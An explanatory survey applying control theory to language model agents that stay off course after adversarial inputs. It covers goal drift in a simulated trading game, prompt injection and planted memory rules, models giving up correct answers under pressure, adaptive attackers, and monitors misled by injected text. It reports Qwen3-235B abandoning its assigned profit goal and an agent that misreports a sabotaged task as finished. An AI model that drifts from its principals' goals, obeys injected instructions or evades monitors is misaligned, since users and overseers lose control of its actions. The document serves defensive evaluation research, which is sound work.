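# Why language model agents stay off course after adversarial inputs: a control-theory account

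## What do control terms mean for an agent that has been attacked?

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a text, takes an action such as a search or a purchase, reads the result and continues. An adversarial input is text or an image that someone places where the agent will encounter it, to divert the agent from its task. The agent often keeps misbehaving after the attack ends. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, has terms for systems that have been pushed off course. We don't yet know whether these terms explain anything about agents. To find out, we first have to define what they mean for an agent.

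Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a trading game in which an agent manages a simulated hedge fund's portfolio quarter by quarter. The agent is assigned one goal, such as maximising profit, while news items and stakeholders' emails push it towards another, such as cutting emissions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested models from 2025 in the same game. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, kept pursuing profit for 30 steps under this pressure, and in one run it wrote that "my sole objective remains profit maximization". The researchers then had a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, play the first 30 steps, during which it drifted into green investing. They gave that history to Qwen3-235B, with the profit goal still in its instructions. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B generally moved the portfolio further from profit, and in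 one run it described a holding as "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability and renewable energy".

The pressure messages continued during those ten steps, so the attack had not quite stopped. But Qwen3-235B had stayed on course under the same kind of message when it started fresh, so the difference was its earlier history.

### The agent loop and the ways into it

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe one turn of an agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the task, a list of tools and the record of earlier turns. The model produces text, which the harness parses as a final answer, a tool call or something malformed. If there is a tool to run, the harness runs it and adds the result to the record. If the record has grown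 too long, the harness shortens it, then starts another turn or stops.

The model's weights stay the same while it works, and Zhang and colleagues stress that it has no memory across steps beyond what the harness puts back into the next prompt. The thing to watch is therefore the effective context, which is the text that can influence the next output, whatever else has been stored or deleted. If the model stays off course, something outside it must be carrying the deviation forward. That could be the record of the conversation, a file or memory entry that the harness reads back in, or the state of the world after the agent has acted on it.

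Attackers use the same channels. A user can insist that a correct answer is wrong. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how models give up correct answers, applies four turns of mounting pressure: flat contradiction, confident assertion, repetition and an appeal to authority. In the trading game the pressure is less direct, and the messages never order the agent to change its goal. An attacker can also hide an instruction in material that the agent fetches, such as a web page, which is called prompt injection. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests a slow version, in which the agent meets the planted instruction in one session and its stored memory carries the instruction into a later session, where the agent faces the decision the attacker wants to influence. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), a benchmark of the same kind of delayed attack, found that attacks that failed at first could still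 leave a risk for later sessions.

### A thermostat and its parts

A thermostat holds a room at a chosen temperature, the setpoint, despite disturbances. The University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* course lists opened doors, changing weather and the number of people in the house as examples. The room is the plant, the thing under control. A thermometer, the sensor, measures its temperature. The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint to get the error. An actuator, such as a valve on the hot-water pipe, then lets in more or less heat. This changes the room's temperature and so the next reading, which closes the loop. The less the temperature moves when somebody opens the door, the better the loop's disturbance rejection.

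Feedback acts only after something undesirable has happened, which a Portland State University lecture lists among its disadvantages. We therefore shouldn't expect it to prevent an agent's first bad move.

| Term | Heated room | Attacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 20 °C | The assigned goal, or the agent's behaviour on the same task without the attack |
| Plant | The room | The model at work in its context and surroundings |
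| Sensor | Thermometer | A check on behaviour: a test, a monitor, or the model rereading its own record |
| Controller | The circuit that compares reading and setpoint | Whatever chooses the correction: harness code, a second model, a person, sometimes the model itself |
| Actuator | Hot-water valve | Whatever applies the correction: an added message, an edited context, a blocked tool call |
| Disturbance | An open door | The adversarial input |

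Control terms fit the agent less closely than they fit the room. No instrument measures an agent's distance from its goal the way a thermometer measures temperature, so evaluators have to compare runs. Arike and colleagues run the same agent with and without pressure. If without pressure it puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its assigned goal, and under pressure it puts in 60%, they score the drift at 0.2. The run without pressure is the baseline, and the difference from it is the deviation.

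An agent runs in a loop by definition, but the loop does not necessarily correct departures from its goal. Tool results show the trading agent that a purchase went through, but not that it served the wrong goal. Unless something compares the agent's conduct with its goal, the agent has no sensor for such departures and runs open-loop with respect to them, like a heater on a timer instead of a thermostat.

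Researchers disagree about what acts as the controller. Zhang and colleagues assign that role to the harness and hold that a better model does not improve the response to an anomaly once it has occurred. The trading results are hard to reconcile with this claim. In the same game and with the same inherited history, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the profit goal, while Qwen3-235B did not. In another test, Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the system prompt halfway through. A reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared its holdings with the new goal and wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" No outside monitor had prompted it. Sensor and controller are therefore roles, and the model fills both in some runs.

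### One number for the deviation

Researchers have published fuller formal models of agents, and *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys work that treats the language model itself as a dynamical system. For the basic vocabulary a single number is enough. Call the deviation x and follow it from turn to turn:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + d(t) − u(t)

Here d is the push from the disturbance in a given turn, u is the correction, and a is the share of the deviation that carries over by itself. When the deviation x is 0, the agent behaves as it would have without the attack. If a were 0, no deviation would carry over to the next turn. If a were 1, each deviation would persist until corrected, and if a were above 1, it would grow by itself.

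Take a = 0.6, chosen for easy arithmetic and not to describe a real agent. Suppose an attack pushes once, with size 1, and nothing corrects it. The deviation is then 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.216, 0.130, 0.078, 0.047, falling below 0.05 after six turns. In general, a share aⁿ of the shock is left after n turns, so a higher carry-over slows the decay a great deal. At a = 0.9, the deviation takes 29 turns to fall below 0.05.

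If the disturbance is instead 0.2 in every turn, the deviation climbs through 0.2, 0.32 and 0.39 and levels off where each turn's loss equals each turn's push. There x = 0.6x + 0.2, so x = 0.5, and in general the deviation settles at d/(1 − a). Engineers call this the steady-state error. It persists as long as the disturbance does, whereas the effect of the single shock, which was five times as strong, vanished within a few turns.

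The two cases also show that an agent can settle without recovering. Settling time is the time the output takes to enter a narrow band around its final value and stay there. The width of the band is a convention. University of Illinois slides on step responses use 5%, while Dunlop (2006), in *Problem 4c*, a note on a course exercise, uses 2%. With a 5% band, both examples settle in six turns. For the shock, the band has to be 5% of the shock itself, because the final value is zero. The agent under constant pressure settles at 0.5, but its recovery time is infinite, because recovery time runs until the deviation re-enters a band around the *baseline* and stays there.

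In the trading game, once the agent has acted against its goal, it starts to receive news that praises the new strategy. This fits neither pattern, because the size of the push depends on what the agent has already done. If the praise adds 0.3x in each turn, it has the same effect as raising the carry-over from 0.6 to 0.9, and a shock takes 29 turns to fade instead of six.

### Correcting the present error and the accumulated one

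The simplest correction is proportional to the present error. Setting u = 0.3x lowers the effective carry-over from 0.6 to 0.3, so a shock of size 1 is below 0.05 after three turns. Under the constant push of 0.2, the deviation now levels off at 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, instead of 0.5. It can't settle at zero, because the correction would then be zero too and nothing would oppose the push.

The amount of correction a loop produces for a given error is its loop gain. Raising the gain shrinks the leftover error but can make the loop unstable. With u = kx, the carry-over becomes 0.6 − k. Once k passes 0.6 this is negative, so each correction overshoots and the deviation swings from side to side. At k = 1.6 the swings no longer die out, and the resting value would still be 0.1. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), the standard textbook, shows the same trade-off in a proportional controller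 that has to follow a change of setpoint. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, but the response oscillates more each time, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. A trading agent that is corrected too strongly might sell sound holdings after every warning.

Integral action removes the leftover deviation by correcting in proportion to the sum of past errors. If we keep the 0.3x and also correct by a tenth of the running total of x, the deviation under the same constant push peaks at 0.24 in the second turn and then shrinks toward zero, falling below 0.05 by turn 13. The running total approaches 2, so the integral correction approaches 0.2, which cancels the push even when the present error is zero.

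Åström and Murray give a general argument that this holds whatever the numbers. If the correction and the error both settle at constant values, the error must be zero, because otherwise the accumulated error would keep growing, and the correction with it. The argument assumes that the system settles, but it does not require the plant to be linear, which is encouraging because a language model hardly resembles a linear system. It applies only to the error as the sensor reports it. If an injected instruction also makes the monitor misreport the error, integral action will hold the agent precisely to the wrong behaviour.

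For an agent, integral action might be a harness that counts off-goal purchases and words its reminder more sharply as the count rises. In the equation, a larger control input u has a larger effect, but experiments would have to show whether a sharper reminder does more to correct the agent.

Actuators also have limits. A fully open throttle is in saturation, so the correction cannot grow even if the error does. The error total keeps growing, however. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes the controller as operating in open loop while this total accumulates. The controller then keeps correcting after the need has passed, until errors in the opposite direction have brought the total back down. This is called windup, and in Åström and Murray's example it carries a car with cruise control past its set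 speed on a steep hill. An agent's nearest equivalent of a fully open throttle might be a reminder that no rewording can make stronger.

### Over, or still acting

Suppose an evaluator finds that an agent has a deviation of about 0.5 thirteen turns after an attack began. The attack may have been a single shock of size 1 that is decaying slowly, with a carry-over of a = 0.95 per turn, which leaves 0.51. Or the carry-over may be only 0.6, with a push of 0.2 still arriving every turn. Removing the source of the push would bring the second agent below 0.05 in five turns. The first agent has no continuing push to remove, so it would need another 46 turns, or a correction, to reach the same level.

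An attack on an agent can continue long after the attacker's last message, because it ends only when nothing that carries it still enters the effective context. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) gives an example. A chat model says, correctly by the answer key, that toads are technically frogs. The user insists that they are different species, and the model agrees. The user then tells it to reset the conversation, ignore the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge only, but it repeats the wrong answer. The withdrawn claim is still in the transcript, which is part of the model's input, so d in the equation has not gone to zero. When Shnaidman removed the history containing the user's pressure, behaviour returned to the clean baseline, by a strict set of criteria, in all 14 pairings of seven models with two question sets.

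These were chat models without tools, and removal is a blunt test. A fresh context, as *Knowledge After Collapse* points out, also strips away the model's own earlier concession. Deletion alone therefore cannot tell whether the user's words or the model's were doing the work. The equation has a place for each. What the attacker wrote belongs to d, since it pushes from outside and someone can delete it. What the agent itself said and did on the strength of it belongs to a, because that is the deviation carrying itself forward. (The line is partly a convention: Zhang and colleagues count the whole context as part of the agent's state.)

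In these terms, the hedge fund case looks more like carry-over than continuing attack. Qwen3-235B showed only minor fluctuations when it received the messages alone, so their push on that model was close to zero. The inherited history added GPT-4o-mini's off-goal purchases and its reasons for making them. However, the history presumably also contained the praise those purchases had attracted, which makes the inference less certain. The drift also generally grew after the takeover, which a carry-over below 1 cannot produce without some push.

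An attack can also do damage that lasts after it ends. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, tested models that steer a simulated robot arm from camera images. They added an adversarial patch of pixels to the images, removed it two seconds after it began to affect the robot's actions, and let the same model continue with clean images. On a set of long manipulation tasks, 36.2% of these runs succeeded, compared with 100% of matching runs without the patch. The attack had changed the positions of the arm and the objects, and the model had to continue from there.

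The same experiment shows the limits of using a single number, x. In comparison runs, Wu and colleagues disturbed the robot with random errors that matched the attack in size at each step, and 89.9% of those runs recovered. When the random errors all pointed in one direction, 87.0% recovered. The attack and the random errors did very different amounts of damage despite their equal size, so where a disturbance takes the robot also matters, and x does not capture that.

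Planted memories are harder to classify. Between the session in which an agent stores a malicious rule and the session in which it reads the rule back, d is zero and the agent may behave well. Anyone who measures x in that interval will find full recovery. When the harness loads the memory, the disturbance returns without any further action by the attacker. Feedback on behaviour can't remove the rule before then because there is no error to correct, so someone would have to inspect the memory itself.

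## How has a language model agent been modelled as a control system?

The formal models start from the text an attacker changes, which the one-variable equation leaves out. In 2023, researchers studied which outputs a prompt can make a language model produce. Since then, mostly in 2026, others have studied what keeps an agent on course.

### Where a prompt can take a model

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether a user can steer a chatbot into any state by choosing the right prompts. They define the state as the contents of the context window, the stretch of recent text that the model reads. Each new token (a word or part of a word) is added to the window, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The window serves as the model's memory, and because the model's own output enters it, the system has feedback.

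Soatto and colleagues call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some input leads to that sentence almost certainly and within finitely many steps. Without "almost certainly", nearly any model would meet the definition, because random sampling can produce almost any sentence with some tiny probability. They conclude that chatbots are controllable, and hence that an adversary could steer one to any state. Their proof assumes that, when inputs and outputs are compared by meaning rather than exact wording, each output has essentially one input that leads to it. They call this assumption the most fragile element of their analysis and concede that testing it would take infeasibly large experiments.

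In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested which outputs are in a language model's reachable set. For a given text already in the context, this set contains every output that the model will produce if someone adds a suitable prompt of at most k tokens. For each of 5,000 passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they searched for a prompt that, when placed before the passage, would make the true next token the model's most likely output. With prompts of up to 10 tokens, they succeeded over 97% of the time on all three models they tested. When the targets were the 75 next tokens to which a model gave the highest probability, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets from the whole vocabulary, success on the model Falcon-7b fell to 46%, but some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens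 or fewer.

These figures are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They also cover only a single output token from models that are now very old. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper bound on what a prompt can do to one layer of self-attention, the part of the model in which tokens exchange information. Their theorem starts with what the layer would output from the existing text alone and removes whatever already points in the desired direction. The added prompt has to cancel the remainder, which has length r. If r is greater than k·c at any position, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target. The constant c depends on the layer's weights, the existing text and a cap on the size of the prompt's vectors. If r = 12 and c = 2, for example, no prompt of five tokens or fewer can reach the target.

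### What reachability implies for an attacked agent

The definition of a reachable set doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt, so if a developer can change a model's output with ten well-chosen tokens, an attacker can too. Both can also use the same tools. For prompts of four tokens or more, Bhargava and colleagues used a search algorithm that other researchers had devised to make safety-trained models produce objectionable content. The study's percentages don't carry over directly to attacks, because an injected instruction usually arrives in the middle of the context, not at the front.

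A defender may also be able to steer the agent back with a prompt. But if the attacker's text is still in the context, the correction has to cancel its effect along with that of the other existing text. The theorem suggests that a short reminder may then be too short, at least within one layer.

Bhargava and colleagues checked the output immediately after the prompt, so their reachability results don't show what the model does afterwards. A model that returned to normal one turn later could have the same reachable set as one that never returned. Their 2023 work therefore explains why an agent is easy to knock off course, but not why it stays off course.

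Luo and colleagues later treated multi-round prompting as an optimal control problem, but without any guarantee of stability or convergence, according to *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025). In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked models for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, scored the result, and told the model the score, the target and the direction of its error, for up to five turns. Without worked examples, none of three small models could reach the full range of targets. With five examples, two of them could, from at least nine in ten conversation openings. Even then, the stories overshot the target instead of converging on it, as happens in a feedback loop with too much gain. Measuring the error exactly therefore does not guarantee a good correction when the correction is made through text.

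### The harness as controller

The 2026 work on agents places control in the harness rather than the prompt. Zhang and colleagues treat the harness as the controller and call the bare model open-loop, because it can correct itself only from results that the harness feeds back. They propose three quantities for judging a harness. The first is stability, which holds if the agent's distance from the set of goal-consistent states does not grow, on average, from one step to the next. The second, context drift, is how far the contents of the context window have moved from their starting point. The third, control lag, is the number of steps between the harness detecting an anomaly and a correction reaching the model.

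These definitions have gaps when an agent is attacked. An agent that has settled at a deviation of 0.5 from its goal is stable under the first definition, because the deviation is no longer growing. Control lag is measured from detection, so it is undefined for an injected instruction that no check detects.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three models under three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks. Switching from the barest harness to the fullest, which added retries, self-checks and the ability to roll back to an earlier state, raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points. Switching models within one harness changed scores by 2.5 to 5 points. This is decent evidence that a harness helps agents recover from ordinary errors. But the researchers had picked models with similar scores, and they did not attack the agents or estimate stability, drift or lag in this experiment.

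Other groups let the harness learn its control policy. In *HarnessMDP* (2026), a learned policy picks the next harness operation based on the state of the run. *HarnessBridge* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small controller that compresses what the model sees and either executes or rejects the actions the model proposes. In *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026), a controller chooses among 729 ways of building the context, and Paul calls it stable if its average reward does not fall as it gains experience. The reward drifted slightly downward in three of four test runs, which Paul plausibly attributes to 60 episodes being far too few to learn about 729 options. This kind of stability concerns learning from task to task, so an agent could have it without ever recovering from an attack within a task.

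### A loop with memory, tools and changeable goals

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) gives the most complete model of the control loop. The plant is a physical system, such as a vehicle, and the AI agent is part of its controller. The state of the loop includes the agent's memory, adjustable parameters, current strategy, workflow and goal. The paper sorts agents into five levels by what they may change while running. At the first level, everything is fixed. An agent at the second level adapts and remembers, one at the third switches between tools or strategies, one at the fourth rearranges its own workflow, and one at the fifth also revises its goals.

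Their main result is a condition under which the loop is provably stable. Suppose that a measure of the loop's distance from its resting point shrinks at rate 1 while the agent changes nothing. Adaptation, delay, switching and goal revision each reduce that rate, and the loop is provably stable if the rate stays above zero. For example, if adaptation reduces the rate by 0.2 and delay reduces it by 0.3, 0.5 remains. If each change of strategy can double the distance, the agent must then wait on average more than ln 2/0.5, or about 1.4 time units, between changes. Without the adaptation and delay, 0.7 time units would be enough. For a simulated two-variable system, the formula gave a minimum of 1.30 seconds between switches, and the limit found in the simulation was about 1.2 seconds.

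Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the bounds needed for the budget may be difficult to verify when a language model makes the decisions. They also set the ambiguity of incoming messages to zero, although prompt injections exploit ambiguity between data and instructions.

The theorem also requires the physical state and the memory, taken together, to decay toward the resting point when the other variables are frozen. In the linear version, the memory fades by itself. But a sentence in a transcript or file keeps its exact wording until something deletes it or pushes it out of the context window. This assumption is less visible but matters more for persistence, because the forgetting it requires seems to be missing when an agent stays off course.

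### Input-to-state stability

The guarantee one would want for an attacked agent is input-to-state stability. A system has it if, for every starting point and every bounded disturbance,

|x(t)| ≤ b(|x(0)|, t) + g(D)

where D is the largest size the disturbance has reached. The term b depends on the initial deviation and shrinks to zero with time. The term g grows with D and is zero when D is zero. In words, a bounded disturbance produces a bounded deviation, a small disturbance produces a small one, and the effect of the starting point wears off. The one-variable model with a carry-over of 0.6 satisfies this with b = 0.6ᵗ·|x(0)| and g = 2.5D.

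If we measure time from the end of the attack, D is zero, so only b remains, and b fades over time. An agent with input-to-state stability therefore always recovers once the disturbance ends. One well-checked case of an agent staying off course after the disturbance has truly gone is enough to prove that the agent lacks this property.

To establish the property is much harder. Boundedness alone is worth little, because a score that runs from 0 to 1 can't deviate by more than 1 whatever happens. An experimenter would have to measure at least the following:

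- The size of a disturbance. Token count is a poor measure, given that four tokens can turn the least likely output into the most likely. A useful measure would have to rank attacks by something other than the damage they do, or the bound becomes circular.
- The decay. This means starting agents at many different deviations, removing every trace of the attack, and following each one for long enough to see whether it returns to its baseline.
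- The response to sustained pressure at each size, for the *worst* attack of that size and not the average one.

In the definition, x is the agent's whole state, including stored memory, so a rule that an attacker plants there counts as a deviation even before it affects the agent's behaviour.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model supervises a fast conventional controller. Du and Chan treat the model's errors as a disturbance that stays within bounds with high probability. If the conventional loop has input-to-state stability, the combined system should stay within a band whose width depends on the size of those errors and on how often the model intervenes. They offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The template protects a power grid or a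 robot from the language model's mistakes, whereas when an attacker diverts an agent, the language model itself needs stabilising.

### Does the mapping hold?

An agent's goal is text in the same context as the attack, so the attack can change it, whereas opening a window can't change a thermostat's setting. Soatto and colleagues model the designer's reminder to "be nice" and the adversary's prompt as two inputs to one function. Eslami and Yu instead make the goal a separate variable, with a limit on how fast it may change and a set of admissible values. A harness can do something similar by keeping a copy of the goal where the model can't edit it and comparing the agent's behaviour with that copy.

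This protects the written goal, but the goal may still lose its influence on the model's behaviour. Qwen3-235B drifted in the trading game even though nobody had overwritten its profit goal. It seems better to treat the written goal as one more input to the model, and to use "setpoint" only for whatever an outside check compares the behaviour with.

The state can also take an enormous number of values, and it changes randomly. Soatto and colleagues put the number of possible contexts at 10 to the power of 30,000 or more, and Paul says a deterministic proof of stability doesn't apply to the model because the model is random. Cheng and colleagues deal with this by coarse-graining, which means measuring one property of the output, dividing its values into a few bins and sampling. Their method doesn't require knowing how the model works. With two bins, safe and unsafe, 368 sampled dialogues are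 enough to find, with 95% confidence, any bin that turns up at least 1% of the time.

That reply works for typical inputs, but the guarantee covers only the distribution the experimenter sampled from, and an attacker searches for rare prompts. Coarse-graining also hides differences that matter later, since two agents in the "safe" bin may have different memories.

The assumption of linearity is a limited problem, because neither input-to-state stability nor Cheng and colleagues' sampling method requires it. The simple model does require it, since it assumes that doubling a disturbance doubles the deviation and that the effect of a single disturbance fades by the same fraction every turn. Researchers can test both assumptions by varying the size of the disturbance.

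The remaining objection is that an attacker, unlike an open door in a room with a thermostat, can watch the system and choose when to push. This can make the attack much more effective. Suppose that a controller over-corrects, so that the carry-over is −0.9 and each deviation swings to the other side. A steady push of 0.2 leaves a deviation of only about 0.1. An adversary who sees each swing and pushes in the same direction, never harder than 0.2, can drive the deviation up to 2, which a test with steady pressure would not reveal.

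Input-to-state stability covers adversarial inputs because its definition applies to every bounded disturbance, including one that an opponent chooses turn by turn. Proving that an agent has this property is difficult. Soatto and colleagues model the problem as a game in which the adversary tries to bring the bot to a toxic state in as few turns as possible, and the bot's objective is to delay that while changing its answers as little as possible. They expect no computationally tractable solution for real chatbots without further assumptions, such as linear dynamics.

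*Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that configures the software monitoring an organisation's computers for intrusions. The agent and the modelled attacker can each choose only from a finite catalogue of actions. Within those limits, the paper proves input-to-state stability against an intelligent adversary, and a computer has checked the proof. The proof holds for any controller that keeps to the catalogue. In the paper's tests, the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5 settled on poorer defences but stayed within bounds.

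The proof does answer the objection, but it covers only attacks in the catalogue and can't make a permitted action wise. In the trading game, buying shares in a green company is a legitimate move, so a catalogue of legitimate moves would not have stopped the drift. The evidence is less reassuring when the attacker writes free text. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes *Tool-Guard*, a defence that screens the descriptions that tell an agent what its tools do. Attackers who only reworded their injections never got past it, but those who knew how it worked and used a program to optimise the poisoned descriptions sometimes did.

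An attacker affects persistence only through the state in which it leaves the agent, because it stops adapting once the attack ends. But the attacker has some choice over that state, and the robot-arm experiment showed how much this can matter. Measurements of the decay term b should therefore start from the states that real attacks leave behind, because random disturbances can make an agent look much better at recovering than it is.

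## How can you tell whether an agent has recovered?

Recovery means a lasting return to the baseline, so an evaluator has to measure the baseline alongside the attacked agent.

### Two runs from the same state

The evaluator first saves everything that can affect the agent's next step: its effective context, stored memory, files and the state of whatever its tools act on. The evaluator then starts two runs from this saved state and gives the adversarial input to only one. After a set number of turns, the evaluator ends the attack, and both runs continue with the same task and the same number of steps left. Without an equal number of steps, an agent that ran out of them would look as if it had failed to recover. The evaluator should also specify whether ending the attack means stopping new adversarial input or deleting the attacker's text, because these are different tests.

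Saving the complete state is hard. Wu and colleagues found that their robot simulator's ordinary snapshot left out the gripper's internal command, the latest camera images and some details of the scene, so a resumed run could differ from the original even without an attack. They used a saved state only if replaying it reproduced the original actions exactly. Hosted language models rarely produce such exact repeats, so evaluators of agents usually have to make many runs of each kind and compare averages.

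Sometimes a second control is needed besides a clean run. Wu and colleagues also tried a patch of random pixels with the same size and position as the adversarial patch. After two seconds of the random patch, 95.7% of runs recovered, so covering part of the image explained little of the adversarial patch's damage. For a text attack, the equivalent control would be harmless text of the same length.

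Recovery also depends on how long the attack lasts. When Wu and colleagues removed the adversarial patch as soon as it began to affect the robot's actions, 77.9% of runs recovered, compared with 36.2% when they removed it after two seconds. A recovery rate therefore applies to an agent under an attack of a particular kind and length.

Evaluators can test a correction with the same kind of pair. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), the harness shows the agent an outdated or blank observation while the environment stays unchanged. Then, from the same task state, one run gets a recovery step and the other continues without one. The recovery step either fetches a fresh observation or asks the agent to rethink its plan with the information it already has. Pairing matters because a recovery step can also do harm. If success rises from 50 tasks in 100 to 55, the step may have rescued five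 tasks, or rescued 25 and ruined 20.

### Settling without recovering

The evaluator next needs a deviation score, which can be anything measurable in both runs, such as the share of a budget spent off-goal or the probability of a particular wrong action. Suppose that an agent without an attack takes the wrong action with probability 0.10. After an attack, the probability falls turn by turn as follows:

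| Turn after the attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong action | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Deviation from the clean 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the band around the final value of 0.30 runs from 0.25 to 0.35. The agent's rate of wrong actions is just outside this band at turn 4 and stays inside it from turn 5, so the settling time is five turns. The band around the clean value of 0.10 runs from 0.05 to 0.15, and the rate never enters it. The agent has settled with a steady-state error of 0.20, and it takes the wrong action three times as often as before the attack.

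An evaluator who checked only whether the behaviour had stopped changing would report success at turn 5. Reporting that three quarters of the deviation had disappeared would also be misleading, though true.

The opposite mistake is to count the whole 0.30 as damage, ignoring the baseline. Some wrong answers are plausible without any pressure, so Shnaidman uses the "hysteresis gap", which is the probability a model still gives to the user's wrong answer, relative to its probability in a clean context.

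Whether an agent counts as recovered can depend on the width of the band. With a band of 0.02, the agent settles at turn 6 instead of turn 5, and with a band of 0.25, it "recovers" at turn 5. The evaluator should therefore choose the width before seeing the results, based on how much extra error would be acceptable in practice. Even 0.05 is generous here, since an agent could pass while making errors 50% more often than before, which is surely too much if the wrong action is a bank transfer to a stranger.

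Recovery also requires the agent to stay in the band. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) simulated populations of agents that attackers had driven into a state the study calls capture. After the experimenters removed the attackers, all four populations left this state but later re-entered it, even though average behaviour had moved back towards its earlier level. A test that stopped at the first exit would have counted four recoveries. One remedy is to require several consecutive turns inside the band and to monitor the agent long enough to observe them.

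A single recovery time also doesn't show how severe the deviation was before the agent recovered. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (Vogel and Langendörfer, 2026), a theoretical paper on networked physical systems, treats peak deviation, decay speed and accumulated harm as separate quantities. If the deviation decays exponentially to zero, the accumulated harm is the peak divided by the decay rate, so a small deviation that fades slowly can do as much harm as a large one that fades fast.

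That formula fails for the agent in the table. Its deviations add up to 2.77 over eight turns, so it is expected to take 2.77 more wrong actions than the clean agent. If the deviation stays at 0.20, another 100 turns add 20 more. The total then grows without limit, so an evaluator can only report it for a stated number of turns.

### How much of the difference is chance?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when neither was attacked. The stochastic floor is how often this happens. The evaluator measures it by running the clean condition twice and comparing the results. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, found a floor of about 35% in one setting where a model repeatedly read its own output. If attacked runs there differ from their paired clean runs 50% of the time, only about 15 percentage points of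 that are above the floor.

In the worked example, a clean agent has a 10% error rate, so two clean runs disagree (one errs and the other does not) in 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of pairs. The attacked agent settles at a 30% error rate, so it then disagrees with a clean agent in 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 34% of pairs, which is 16 percentage points above the 18% floor.

The 16-point rise in disagreement above the floor is smaller than the 20-point rise in the probability of the wrong action. If q is the probability of the wrong action in clean runs and p is the probability in attacked runs, disagreement above the floor equals (p − q)(1 − 2q), which here is 0.20 × 0.80. At q = 0.5 the second factor is zero, so disagreement would stay at the floor whatever the attack did. When an evaluator can say which action is wrong, comparing the probabilities directly is better. Disagreement is more useful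 for open-ended text, where runs can end in many different places and none of them is simply wrong.

Comparing probabilities accounts for the clean error rate, but chance still affects the result because the evaluator has to estimate both probabilities from a limited number of runs. With 20 runs for each probability, an estimated deviation of 0.20 has a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.44. The evaluator could then mistake the agent in the table for a recovered one, because the difference from baseline would not be statistically significant. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either way takes roughly 460 runs for each probability.

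A non-significant difference is weak evidence of recovery, and small experiments are the most likely to produce one. To show that an agent has recovered, an evaluator needs a confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely within the tolerance band. Evaluators can read the probability of each possible answer directly from some models, which avoids much of this work for a single choice but not for a long run with many choices.

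### Runs that never come back

The agent in the table has no recovery time to average, but leaving it out would be a serious mistake. Medical statisticians avoid this mistake with survival analysis, a standard method that includes patients who are still alive when a study ends. These patients are called right-censored cases, because they have no recorded time of death but are known to have survived at least until the study ended.

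*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied this method to conversations in which a model first answered a question correctly and then received up to eight adversarial follow-ups, including misleading hints, emotional appeals and claims about what experts think. The data covered nine models and 36,951 turns. Of the 140 conversations in the test set, 88 produced a wrong answer, on average in round 5.7. The other 52 were still correct at round 8 and were counted as censored there. Averaging only the 88 failures would make the models look more fragile than they were.

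With recovery times, the same omission flatters the agent, because the runs that remain are the ones that returned. Suppose an evaluator follows ten attacked runs for eight turns:

- One returns to baseline at turn 2, two at turn 3, one at turn 4 and one at turn 7.
- Two are still off course when their task ends at turn 5.
- Three are still off course at turn 8.

The five runs that returned took 3.8 turns on average. Survival analysis instead uses the share of runs that returned at each turn, out of those still off course and under observation. These shares are 1/10, 2/9, 1/7 and, at turn 7, 1/4, because only four runs were left by then. The estimated share still off course after turn 8 is 9/10 × 7/9 × 6/7 × 3/4 = 45%. It first falls below half at turn 7, so the median recovery time is seven turns, nearly twice the average for the runs that returned.

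The calculation assumes that the two runs that ended at turn 5 would have been as likely to return as the others. That is doubtful if the attack made them end early, for example because the agent declared a sabotaged task finished. If a run ends with an irreversible act, such as publishing a password, the evaluator should count it as one that can never recover.

Li and colleagues measured only how long a model lasted before its first wrong answer, so their results don't show whether any model later went back to the right one. They also used the analysis to build a system that warns when a model is about to leave its baseline. It raised an alert before the error in 76% of the failing conversations and gave false alarms in 19% of the others. The same statistics would work for recovery if timing started at the end of the attack and stopped when the model made a lasting return to its baseline.

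### What existing measures count as recovery

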